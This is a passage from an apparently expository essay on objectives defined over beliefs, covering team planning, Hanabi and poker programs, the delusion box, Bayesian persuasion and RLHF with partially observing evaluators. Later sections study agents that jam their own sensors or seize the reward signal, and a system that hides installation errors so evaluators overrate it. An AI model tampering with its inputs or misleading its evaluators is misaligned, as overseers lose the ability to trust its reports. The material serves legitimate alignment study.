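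Nobody has to play this role in practice. The coordinator's choice depends only on common information, so each member can work it out and follow the relevant part. Nayyar and colleagues prove that every strategy of the team corresponds to a strategy of the coordinator with the same expected total reward, and vice versa. The coordinator is a single agent who cannot see the state, so her problem is a POMDP. If $\beta$ is the public belief, $x_i$ the private information of member $i$ and $g_i$ the prescription for that member, Bellman's equation becomes

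$$V(\beta) = \max_{g_1,\dots,g_n} \mathbb{E}\big[R(s, g_1(x_1),\dots,g_n(x_n)) + \gamma V(\beta')\big], \qquad \beta' = U(\beta, g, z)$$

where $z$ is what the members share next. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) lists several special cases, such as delayed sharing of the state, in which researchers had already used variants of this idea.

The coordinator also has fewer options to compare. Suppose two members each see one common signal and one private signal, and every signal and action has two possible values. A member's strategy gives an action for each of the four signal combinations, so there are 16 strategies per member and 256 pairs. The coordinator already knows the common signal, so a prescription only has to give an action for each value of the private signal, and each member has four possible prescriptions. She compares 4 × 4 = 16 pairs for each value of the common signal,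 or 32 in all.

The earlier difficulty with observers who understand the agent was that the meaning of an action depends on the whole policy. Here the coordinator chooses the meaning along with the action. At the junction, an agent heading for L does equally well by going left or ahead, and one heading for R loses 2 by going left. Suppose that a partner sees the move and then guesses the destination, and that the team gains 4 if he is right. There are four prescriptions for the agent:

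| If heading for L | If heading for R | Partner's belief in L after "ahead" | Expected team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | ahead | 0 | 4 |
| ahead | left | 1 | 3 |
| ahead | ahead | 0.5 | 2 |
| left | left | (never happens) | 1 |

Each prescription has a value because it determines what the partner will infer, whereas going ahead has no value on its own. Two agents who improved their strategies one at a time could get stuck in the second row. If the partner takes "ahead" to mean L, an agent heading for R does better to go left and lose 2 than to go ahead and mislead the partner, and the partner has no reason to change his interpretation either. The coordinator finds the first row because it compares whole prescriptions.

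The reward can also depend on the public belief itself, since this belief changes by a fixed rule once the coordinator has chosen the prescriptions. But a member can then gain by departing from the best plan while the others still believe in it, like the woman planning a surprise proposal. With an ordinary shared reward, no member can gain by departing, because the coordinator has already considered whatever plan would result. The coordinator's recursion therefore finds the best plan under commitment when the reward depends on beliefs, and the members still need some way to bind themselves to it.

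### Learning conventions in Hanabi

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees every hand except her own. They build five stacks in ascending order, for a maximum score of 25. A player can spend her turn on a hint about the colour or rank of a partner's cards, but hints are scarce, so good players use them to convey more than their literal content.

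*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) applied the coordinator idea to this game. Its program keeps a public belief about all the hands and chooses a prescription at each turn. When a player acts, the program rules out the hands for which the prescription gives a different action.

Exact calculation is infeasible because two players can start with $6.2 \times 10^{13}$ different pairs of hands. Foerster and colleagues therefore keep a separate distribution for each card and treat the cards as approximately independent. The number of prescriptions also grows exponentially with the number of possible private observations, so a neural network chooses the action for each one separately.

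The players also need to experiment to learn, but a partner can infer very little from an action chosen at random. Foerster and colleagues let the players draw a whole prescription at random using a shared random seed, so each player knows exactly which rule the other is following.

The players developed conventions. For example, a hint about red or yellow cards came to mean that the partner could play her newest card, and she did so on her next turn in more than 80% of cases. Foerster and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the players' information about their hands came from conventions rather than from literal hints and card counting.

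The program averaged 24.17 points and got a perfect score in 58.6% of two-player games. The best handwritten program averaged 23.37 points, with 52.6% perfect games. Foerster and colleagues also trained a neural network without the Bayesian belief, and it averaged 23.92 points, with 47.5% perfect games. Earlier learning programs had scored around 15, so most of the program's advantage over them did not come from the Bayesian belief.

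### Why the value of a state is not enough

Programs for chess and Go look some moves ahead, estimate the value of each position they reach, and choose the move that leads to the best one. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a version of rock-paper-scissors to show why this method fails when players have private information. The winner gains 1 point, or 2 if either player chose scissors, and the loser loses the same amount.

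In equilibrium, each player chooses rock with probability 0.4, paper with probability 0.4, and scissors with probability 0.2. Against this mixture, rock loses 1 with probability 0.4 and wins 2 with probability 0.2. Paper wins 1 with probability 0.4 and loses 2 with probability 0.2, and scissors wins 2 as often as it loses 2. All three choices have an expected value of 0.

Now suppose player 1 moves first, without player 2 seeing the move, and looks one step ahead. She can reach three states, each with an equilibrium value of 0. Because these values are equal, she can't use them to find the proportions 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and always choosing rock looks as good as any mixture. But rock is worth 0 only if she does not choose it too often, since an opponent who knew she always chose it would choose paper and win every time.

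A value defined on beliefs does recover the mixture. Suppose player 2 knows that player 1 chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, and replies as well as he can. Her expected result is then

$$V(r,p,s) = \min\big(p-2s,\;\; 2s-r,\;\; 2r-2p\big)$$

where the three terms are her results against rock, paper and scissors. Always choosing rock gives −1 and choosing each with probability 1/3 gives −0.33. Only the equilibrium mixture gives 0, and no mixture does better. Because the opponent picks the worst reply for her, the value is a minimum of linear functions and therefore concave in the belief about her move, not convex as in a POMDP.

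### ReBeL

Brown and colleagues turn such games into games without private information. Suppose a dealer gives each of two players one card from a deck of 52, and a player can fold, call or raise. In the altered game, only a referee sees the cards. Each player announces the probability that she would take each action with each possible card, and the referee picks her action at random using the probabilities for the card she actually holds. Everyone can then use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of all cards. The two games are strategically identical if players in the original know each other's strategies. The state of the altered game includes 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold, and a move consists of 156 probabilities, one for each combination of card and action.

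ReBeL, a program by Brown and colleagues, learns the values of public beliefs by playing against itself. At each decision it solves a small part of the game with an iterative method for finding equilibria, and uses the learned values where the search stops. When Brown and colleagues trained the value network on random beliefs instead of those that arose in play, it learned nothing useful.

An opponent does not announce his strategy, so ReBeL can't compute the true public belief. Computing the belief as if he played the equilibrium ReBeL has found would let him exploit it. If the computed strategy for player 1 is to play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.4001, 0.3999 and 0.2, always choosing paper is a best reply, and an opponent who foresees that reply will choose scissors. Brown and colleagues instead stop the iterative search at a random iteration and compute the beliefs from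 that iteration's strategies. ReBeL may then choose rock with certainty on one occasion, as long as it chooses rock 40% of the time overall. They prove that this method approximates an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game if the learned values are accurate enough.

In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a leading professional, over 7,500 hands. It won an average of 0.165 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.069 (the big blind is the larger of two compulsory bets). In small versions of Liar's Dice, a perfect opponent could win between 0.015 and 0.024 per game against ReBeL, compared with about 0.002 or less against an equilibrium method applied to the whole game. However, the whole-game method soon becomes impractical as games grow.

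### Games with far more hidden information

The public belief has to cover everything that any player might privately know. In Texas hold'em, a player has one of 1,326 possible hands. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than $10^{33}$ possible ways.

The strongest recent results in such games come from methods that do not compute a public belief. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a program that learns a policy by playing against itself. A separate network learns to generate plausible arrangements of the hidden pieces from what a player has seen. Before each move, Ataraxos generates some arrangements, plays out the candidate moves under each, and adjusts the learned policy slightly towards the moves that did well.

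This also avoids the problem in modified rock-paper-scissors. If the learned policy is already 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, all three moves do equally well against it and the adjustment barely changes the mixture. The policy stores the proportions, so the search doesn't have to reconstruct them from values.

Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss, although only he could adapt to his opponent between games. Training cost a few thousand dollars. The same techniques set new records in Hanabi for two to five players, using about a hundredth of the previous record-holder's computation in the two-player game. In 2025 the best Hanabi results therefore no longer depended on the explicit public belief that Foerster and colleagues had used.

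Other recent programs simplify the belief. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) adapts ReBeL's approach to competitive Pokémon battles by assuming that the opponent knows everything about the program's team. The belief then has to cover only what the opponent is hiding. The resulting strategy is cautious because it never relies on the opponent's ignorance, but it misses chances to exploit that ignorance. *MAPLE* (2026) searches from a sample of possible states, since listing all of them is infeasible in most such games. States drawn uniformly are often far from the true one, so *MAPLE* trains a network to distinguish the true state from other possible ones.

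In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, so they have little information in common. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports superhuman play in this game using a search method that does not rely on common knowledge.

Exact methods remain useful for planning in small problems. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) classifies the coordinator's problem as an exact reduction, meaning that a theorem guarantees it preserves values and solutions. Another exact reduction covers teams that share nothing while they act. The state is then a distribution over the world and all private histories, and the planner can predict exactly how it changes. To compute this state, however, the planner must already know how the world changes and what each member is likely to observe, so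 an agent still learning these things can't use the reduction directly.

### Teams rewarded for what they jointly know

A team may also have information as its goal. Lauri, Heinänen and Frintrop (2017), in *Multi-Robot Active Information Gathering with Periodic Communication*, extend the ρ-POMDP to teams and call the result a ρDec-POMDP. Its reward depends on the joint belief $b$, which takes account of everything that all members have observed:

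$$\rho(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)R(s,a) - \alpha H(b)$$

During the task, a member usually can't compute $b$, because it has seen only its own observations. A central planner can evaluate the reward in advance by going through every combination of observations the members might make. Lauri and colleagues also have the robots exchange all their observations at regular intervals, which makes the joint belief public and lets the team plan again from it.

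In their simulation, two small aircraft track a target among four locations. Each can use a camera or a radar, but radar carries a larger penalty and the two radars interfere with each other. Over 51 decisions, the planned policy scored between −89.8 and −90.1, whether the aircraft communicated at every step or every third step. A simple rule of taking turns with the radar scored −90.7, a difference within the margin of error. Fixed roles scored −95.0 and random choices −104.2. Taking turns therefore provided nearly all the benefit of coordination in this task.

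Lauri and colleagues then had two real robots track a third. Once a second, each tracker chose one of five sectors to watch, and overlapping sectors could corrupt the readings. They compared the resulting position estimates with an estimate that used all the sensor data. The squared errors added up to 143.4 for the planned policy, 178.4 for a fixed sweep across the sectors and 519.7 for random choices. The sweep caused interference in 41 time steps and the planned policy in 2. They gave no measure of how much these totals would vary between runs.

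Planning for a team takes a lot of computation even in small problems. To plan three steps, each aircraft needs an action for each of the 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 sequences of observations it might have made. With two actions to choose from, each aircraft has about 2 million policies, and the pair has more than 4 trillion. A single agent can replace a reward for certainty with a reward for correct guesses, but Lauri and colleagues decided against this for teams because the guesses would be extra actions, which would further increase the number of policies.

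*Multi-agent active perception with prediction rewards* later reduced the computation by adding guesses only after the last step. Each member guesses from its own observations, and the team receives the average score. This reward depends only on states and actions, so any planner for ordinary team problems can use it. On average, the individual guesses score no better than a single guess based on everyone's observations. The paper proves that planning for individual guesses loses the team at most twice the largest possible gap between the two scores.

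Planning for individual guesses can lead a team to skip useful observations. Suppose two robots have to find out whether two switches are in the same position, and each robot can check one switch for a penalty of 0.1. Each switch is equally likely to be up or down, so one reading alone gives no information about whether they match, and the plan is for neither robot to look. Both readings together would settle the question, so the team gives up 0.69 nats of information to avoid a total penalty of 0.2. The paper states that planning this way loses nothing if the members' observations are independent of each other, but these two readings are independent, so that condition cannot be sufficient as stated.

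In experiments, the new planner handled eight-step problems, while an earlier one ran out of memory beyond five steps. But the longer plans brought no benefit. In the aircraft task, the new planner's best score for six to eight steps was −1.789, against −1.725 for the earlier planner with five. In a task where two rovers collect samples, the corresponding scores were −3.333 and −2.981.

### What the agents must agree on

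Agents can use a public belief only if they all compute the same one, which requires a common prior, a common model and knowledge of each other's prescriptions. Foerster and colleagues' Hanabi agents meet this requirement because they train together. A new partner who did not know that a red hint means "play your newest card" would misunderstand the hint.

Agents that agree on values also need a shared rule for choosing among optimal joint actions. For the two drivers on a narrow road, the coordinator's equation gives the value of coordinating but doesn't determine which side to choose. Garrido-Merchán makes this point about treating a team as a single planner, which preserves the optimal value but loses the information about which optimal joint action each agent will select.

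The number of prescriptions also limits this approach. In the simplified card game with 52 cards and three actions, a player has $3^{52}$, or about $6 \times 10^{24}$, deterministic prescriptions. In two-player zero-sum games, the shape of the value function lets ReBeL search without listing every prescription, but its networks still need an input for each piece of private information a player might have.

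If agents have partly different goals, a public belief may have no single value. In the Stag Hunt, both hunters get 40 in one equilibrium and 20 in another, but the public belief before they choose is the same. Planning backwards therefore requires knowing which equilibrium will follow. This problem does not arise for a team, which can take the best available value, or in a two-player zero-sum game, where all equilibria have the same value.

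An agent in an interactive POMDP does not need this agreement and can plan with a partner it has never met, but it has to accept how the partner already interprets actions. If a stranger at the junction reads "ahead" as a sign of L, an agent heading for R has to lose 2 to make itself understood. A team that plans in common can instead agree that "ahead" means R. Foerster and colleagues add that a public belief removes the need for beliefs about beliefs about beliefs, because every member can compute it and knows that the others can too.

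## Whether belief-defined objectives reward true beliefs

Team members who plan from a public belief draw correct conclusions from one another's actions because everyone knows which prescriptions are in use. Most agents have no such arrangement, so an agent whose reward depends on a belief may get as much reward from a false belief as from a true one, and the false belief may be easier to produce.

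### Certainty and accuracy

If an agent updates its beliefs correctly, rewarding it for certainty also rewards it for accuracy. Suppose the Tiger agent's reward is the negative entropy of its own belief. It cannot expect to push that belief towards "left", because its expected next belief equals its current one. It can expect to become more certain, but only by listening. That certainty is justified, because when its belief in "left" reaches 0.97, the tiger is on the left 97% of the time.

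Suppose the agent jams its microphone so that it always indicates "left". If the agent's model includes the jamming, the signal is equally likely wherever the tiger is, so the belief stays at 0.5 and the agent gains nothing. But the part of the program that updates the belief may still treat every signal as 85% accurate. In that case, three signals raise the belief in "left" to 0.995 and lower the belief's entropy from 0.69 nats to 0.03, although the tiger is on the left only half the time. A planner that used the same faulty model would not foresee this gain, but an agent that learns by trial and error can discover without a model that jamming the microphone leads to reward.

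The designer could instead reward the agent with the log score of its belief, which has the same expected value as minus the entropy if the agent updates correctly. With the jammed microphone the two differ, and the log score averages −2.6, far worse than the −0.69 that the agent gets by staying at 50/50. The agent no longer has a reason to jam the microphone, but computing the score requires a source other than that microphone to show where the tiger is.

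### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), give this kind of tampering a general form. Their delusion box sits between the environment and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent sends the environment an action and sends the box a program $d$. If the environment produces the observation $o_e$, the agent receives $d(o_e)$. They consider four idealised agents with unlimited computing power, which differ mainly in their objectives:

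| Agent | What it wants | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | a high reward signal | sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | observations that show a goal reached, as soon as possible | produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | correct predictions of its next observation | produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | to rule out as many possible environments as it can | avoids using it constantly |

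Ring and Orseau argue for these claims but do not present their arguments as full proofs. Let $P$ be the probability that the box exists, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward, out of a maximum of 1, that the reward-seeking agent can get without it. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step, and not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent therefore uses the box once $P$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, which is 2/3 if $\bar r$ is 0.5. The goal-seeking agent needs even less evidence. If reaching the goal honestly takes ten steps, faking it takes three, and each step of delay halves the value, using the box is better once $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or 1/128.

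The reward-seeking agent need not believe anything false. The box can change only the reward signal, so the agent may know exactly what is happening in the world without caring about it. The prediction-seeking agent does aim for accuracy, and all its predictions are correct, but they are about a trivial sequence that it generates itself, and it has blocked its own observations of everything else.

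The knowledge-seeking agent seeks a history that it would originally have thought very improbable, because each surprising observation rules out environments that predicted something else. It wrote the box's program itself, so the output teaches it nothing about the environment beyond the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. I find no support for so broad a conclusion in their argument, which shows that the agent keeps looking at the world but not whether it does anything useful there.

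The objective also rewards randomness. Each coin toss roughly halves the probability of the history, so the agent could watch coin tosses indefinitely. Rewarding information about one particular hidden state avoids this, because the tosses don't change the agent's belief about that state.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agents' programs. In a simplified case, the reward-seeking agent's best behaviour becomes the same as that of an agent that wants only to survive unmodified, because only modification could stop the reward.

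### Utility computed from a model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replies that the trouble comes from defining utility on observations. His agent first infers a model of the environment from its history $h$ of actions and observations, and then computes utility from what the model implies about the environment:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

Here $q$ is the most probable model and $z$ is a possible history of the environment's internal states. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs. He can't see them but believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are regardless of what he is looking at. A film does not mislead him about them, because his model of the world represents films as make-believe.

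Suppose an agent wants a lamp to be lit and thinks it is lit with probability 0.9, so its utility is 0.9. The agent could use the delusion box to show itself a bright lamp, but its model includes the box, so the picture would not raise the probability. The picture would also stop the agent from noticing a broken bulb. The utility is linear in the agent's belief about the environment, so it is an ordinary expected reward over states, computed with a model the agent has to learn.

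However, using only the most probable model to define utility can give an agent a reason to avoid evidence. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that a utility of this kind must be a function of the whole history, because the model is. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.6 to a model in which its utility is 1 and 0.4 to one in which it is 0, and that it will always use whichever model is more probable at the time. Its utility is now 1. A signal that identifies the right model 85% of the time could make it switch. By its present model there is a 15% chance of that, so it expects only 0.85 after looking and would give up some utility to avoid the evidence. Weighting the models by their probabilities removes this incentive, because the utility is then 0.6 now and 0.6 on average after looking.

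Hibbard also acknowledges that the designer has to describe what matters, for example with text or images, before the agent has learned its model, and that the description may match nothing in the model. He acknowledges too that he relies on two examples and has no general proof that such agents avoid self-delusion. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* responds to the worry that the model may be inaccurate by pointing out that a bad model causes simpler disasters, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. That is a fair answer for ordinary mistakes, which the agent has every reason to correct, but it does not cover a training process that rewards the agent whenever its model represents the situation as good.

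### One false belief for ten true ones

Scoring beliefs against the facts can still reward a false belief if the belief affects the facts. In a 2013 example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she believes to degree $q$ that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten will come out to play with probability $1-q/2$. Emily has to form beliefs about all eleven.

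The Brier score penalises each belief by its squared distance from the truth, which counts as 1 or 0. If Emily is certain of the child in front of her, each of the others comes out with probability 1/2. Her best belief about each is then 1/2, and the penalties add up to $10 \times 0.25 = 2.5$. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, she incurs a penalty of 1, but all ten others will come out and she can be sure of it, so her total is 1. In general, her expected penalty is

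$$(1-q)^2 + 10\cdot\frac q2\Big(1-\frac q2\Big) = 1 + 3q - 1.5q^2$$

which rises steadily from 1 to 2.5 as $q$ goes from 0 to 1. She does best to deny what she plainly sees. With exactly four children in the summerhouse the total would be 1 whatever she believed, and with fewer than four she would do best to believe her eyes. The log score makes outright denial infinitely costly, but with ten children it still favours a belief of only about 0.06, for a total penalty of 4.2 against 6.9 for honesty.

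Epistemic consequentialists hold that people who can choose their beliefs should choose those that will be most accurate overall. Taken literally, this means Emily should deny that the child is there. Critics find that absurd, since she has conclusive evidence to the contrary. Some of them conclude that accuracy in other beliefs cannot compensate for ignoring evidence.

Others keep accuracy as the aim but compare beliefs while holding the facts fixed. Whatever the ten children do, Emily reduces the penalty by believing in the visible child, so she should believe in it. This resembles the equilibrium approach to choosing a policy, in which an agent takes other people's beliefs as given, while the literal verdict resembles commitment. Holding the facts fixed needs a defence, because ordinary decision theory judges an act by all its effects, and well-known arguments that derive the laws of probability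 from the pursuit of accuracy depend on ignoring some of those effects.

A consequentialist can also count Emily's beliefs about combinations, such as whether the visible child and the third child from the summerhouse will both be outside. Her expected Brier penalty, averaged over every proposition that can be built from the original eleven, is 0.25 if she is honest and 0.50 if she denies that the visible child is there. Outright denial no longer beats honesty, although a belief of about 0.4 in the visible child still does, very slightly. Greaves found that a causal version of the theory handles most of her puzzles, but that no version matches intuition in cases like this one.

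### Persuading someone who understands

The averaging property can still limit what an agent achieves when the belief belongs to somebody else. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study a sender who chooses an investigation and must truthfully report its result to a receiver. Both start with the same belief, and the receiver knows which investigation the sender chose.

In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of the facts. The judge wants the right verdict, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially put that probability at 0.3. Without an investigation the judge always acquits, and with a conclusive one she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. It incriminates $0.3 + 0.7 \times 3/7 = 60\%$ of defendants, and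 half of those are guilty. The judge's belief after an incriminating report is therefore exactly 0.5, so she convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

No investigation can achieve a conviction rate above 0.6. The judge's beliefs after the investigation must average 0.3, and every conviction requires a belief of at least 0.5, so the conviction rate $c$ must satisfy $0.5c \le 0.3$. More generally, let $v(\mu)$ be the sender's payoff when the receiver's belief is $\mu$. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender's highest achievable expected payoff is the concave closure of $v$, evaluated at the prior. The concave closure is the lowest concave function that never falls below $v$. The prosecutor's payoff jumps from 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, so its concave closure is $2\mu$ up to 0.5 and 1 after that, which gives 0.6 at the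 prior of 0.3.

A sender does best to reveal everything if her payoff is convex in the receiver's belief, and nothing if it is concave. If a job applicant's reward is the employer's estimate of her talent, it is linear in his belief, so no test he understands will raise it on average, provided she knows no more about her talent than he does.

The judge's beliefs are accurate in the sense that half of the defendants she thinks 50% likely to be guilty are guilty. But the investigation does not make her verdicts correct more often. She is right 70% of the time, as she would be if she acquitted everyone.

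The model assumes that the sender can commit to reporting whatever he finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow give two examples of such commitment: prosecutors' legal duty to disclose evidence and the requirement that researchers register drug trials in advance. They also show that a sender who cannot commit never gains more than one who can, so the concave closure is an upper limit on the sender's payoff from other forms of communication with the same receiver.

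The limit changes if the two parties start from different beliefs. Alonso and Câmara examine this case in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*. If the prosecutor thinks 80% of defendants are guilty and the judge thinks 30% are, he expects a conclusive investigation to raise her average belief in guilt to 80%, while she expects it to stay at 30%. He need not mislead her, because he expects the facts to support his case.

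### Persuading someone who does not

Kamenica (2019) notes that the theory of persuasion concentrates on people who understand how the information reaching them is generated. Suppose the prosecutor in fact incriminates everyone, and the judge doesn't know it:

| Who the investigation incriminates | What the judge assumes | Convictions | Her average belief in guilt | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
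| only the guilty | the truth | 30% | 0.3 | 100% |
| the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent | the truth | 60% | 0.3 | 70% |
| everyone | the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent | 100% | 0.5 | 30% |
| everyone | only the guilty | 100% | 1.0 | 30% |

To see what has happened to the averaging property, let $P_\pi(o)$ be the true probability of report $o$ under the sender's policy $\pi$, and let $P_\beta(o)$ be its probability under the policy $\beta$ that the receiver expects. If $b_0$ is her prior and $b_\beta(o)$ her belief after the report, her average belief is

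$$\sum_o P_\pi(o)\,b_\beta(o) = b_0 + \sum_o \big[P_\pi(o)-P_\beta(o)\big]\,b_\beta(o)$$

The last sum is zero if the judge understands the policy. If she does not, the sender can increase it by sending the most convincing report more often, limited only by the most favourable belief that any available report can produce. The judge is then also worse off than with no investigation, which could not happen if she understood the policy. She might eventually notice that no report clears anyone, just as the learning observers in the path-planning experiments came to recognise an agent's habits.

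### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human evaluators compare pairs of results, a program infers a reward that would explain their choices, and developers then train the system to maximise that reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the evaluators see only part of what the system did.

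Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a sequence of states $s$, $O(s)$ what the evaluator sees of it, and $B(s'\mid o)$ the probability that she gives to the sequence $s'$ after seeing $o$. She prefers results that she expects to be better. If the states fully determine what she sees, and the program wrongly assumes that she sees everything, then with unlimited data it infers the value

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s'\mid O(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

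up to a constant. The system therefore learns to maximise the evaluator's estimate, which is an objective defined over her belief. Lang and colleagues show that if she knew the system's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, her estimates would be right on average and the problem would disappear, but they consider this unrealistic.

In one of their examples, the system installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The system can suppress error messages, so if the log doesn't mention the software, the installation may have failed or the system may never have tried. To see how the incentive arises, suppose with invented values that a successful installation is worth 10, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0, and that half of all attempts succeed. When the log doesn't mention the software, the evaluator thinks there is a 25% chance that the system hid a failure.

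| What the system does | True expected value | Evaluator's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Installs normally | 3 | 3 |
| Installs and hides errors | 2 | 4.25 |
| Does not try | 0 | −1.5 |

Training favours hiding errors unless the evaluator's suspicion that a silent log hides an error exceeds 2/3. In Lang and colleagues' experiments with a simulated evaluator, the system switched from hiding errors to installing normally at the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

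They define two kinds of failure. In deceptive inflation, the system makes the evaluator overestimate its results more than a truly optimal system would, and is rated higher as a result. In overjustification, the system makes her underestimate its results less than a truly optimal system would, but gets worse results. They prove that if the policies that look best are not the best ones, training produces at least one of these failures. This follows because the evaluator's average estimate minus the true value equals her average overestimation minus her average underestimation. This difference is larger for a policy that looks better than the optimal one but is worse, so overestimation must have risen or underestimation must have fallen.

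Making the evaluator more suspicious can replace one failure with the other. In a second example, a silent log usually means the system succeeded, but the system can also print a long report that the evaluator would rather not read. If she assumes that a silent log means the system did nothing, it prints the report every time to prove that it did the work.

These examples are deliberately small. For larger systems, Lang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, which found that deceptive behaviour emerged from training when evaluators saw only part of the result or had little time.

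### Rewarding accurate beliefs in others

An objective defined over another person's belief can also give an agent a reason to inform that person, as it does for a legible robot. Callaghan and colleagues' experiment with a virtual learner suggests that people can make good use of what they are told.

Whether a belief-defined objective rewards true beliefs depends largely on how the designer scores the belief. Suppose an assistant thinks a claim is true with probability 0.85 and has to report on it to a user who will believe whatever it reports. If the assistant is rewarded for how certain she is of the claim, it does best to tell her that the claim is certainly true. If it is rewarded by the log score of her belief, it does best to report its own estimate, because the log score is a proper scoring rule. The log score works only if somebody later checks the claim and the assistant cannot influence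 whether the claim turns out to be true.

Accurate statements may not be enough either. Sin and colleagues rewarded vision-language models for stating accurate beliefs, and one of the models came to rely too heavily on its stated beliefs.

A learning program can take account of what its evaluator cannot see. In four tests with simulated evaluators, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A version given the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues consider one of those successes luck. This method can fail because different values may explain the same feedback. In the installation example, a success looks the same whether or not the system suppressed errors, so the feedback determines only an average of the values of those two outcomes. The program may then infer that suppressing errors is good in itself. Where the feedback does determine the values, small mistakes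 about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values.

Lang and colleagues also suggest combining partial evaluations with complete ones that take more effort, as Mallen and Belrose have proposed. With the invented values above, hiding errors earns 4.25 when the evaluator reads only the log and 2 when she inspects the whole system. If the system cannot predict which evaluation it will get and training averages the two, installing normally becomes the better policy only when she inspects the whole system more than 56% of the time. If her suspicion of silent logs is 50%, that threshold falls to a third.

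The evaluator could also ask the system about what she cannot see. Researchers call this eliciting latent knowledge, and Lang and colleagues describe it as an unsolved problem. The system's answer is one more thing she observes, so if training rewards answers she finds convincing, the system has the same incentive to mislead her in its answers.
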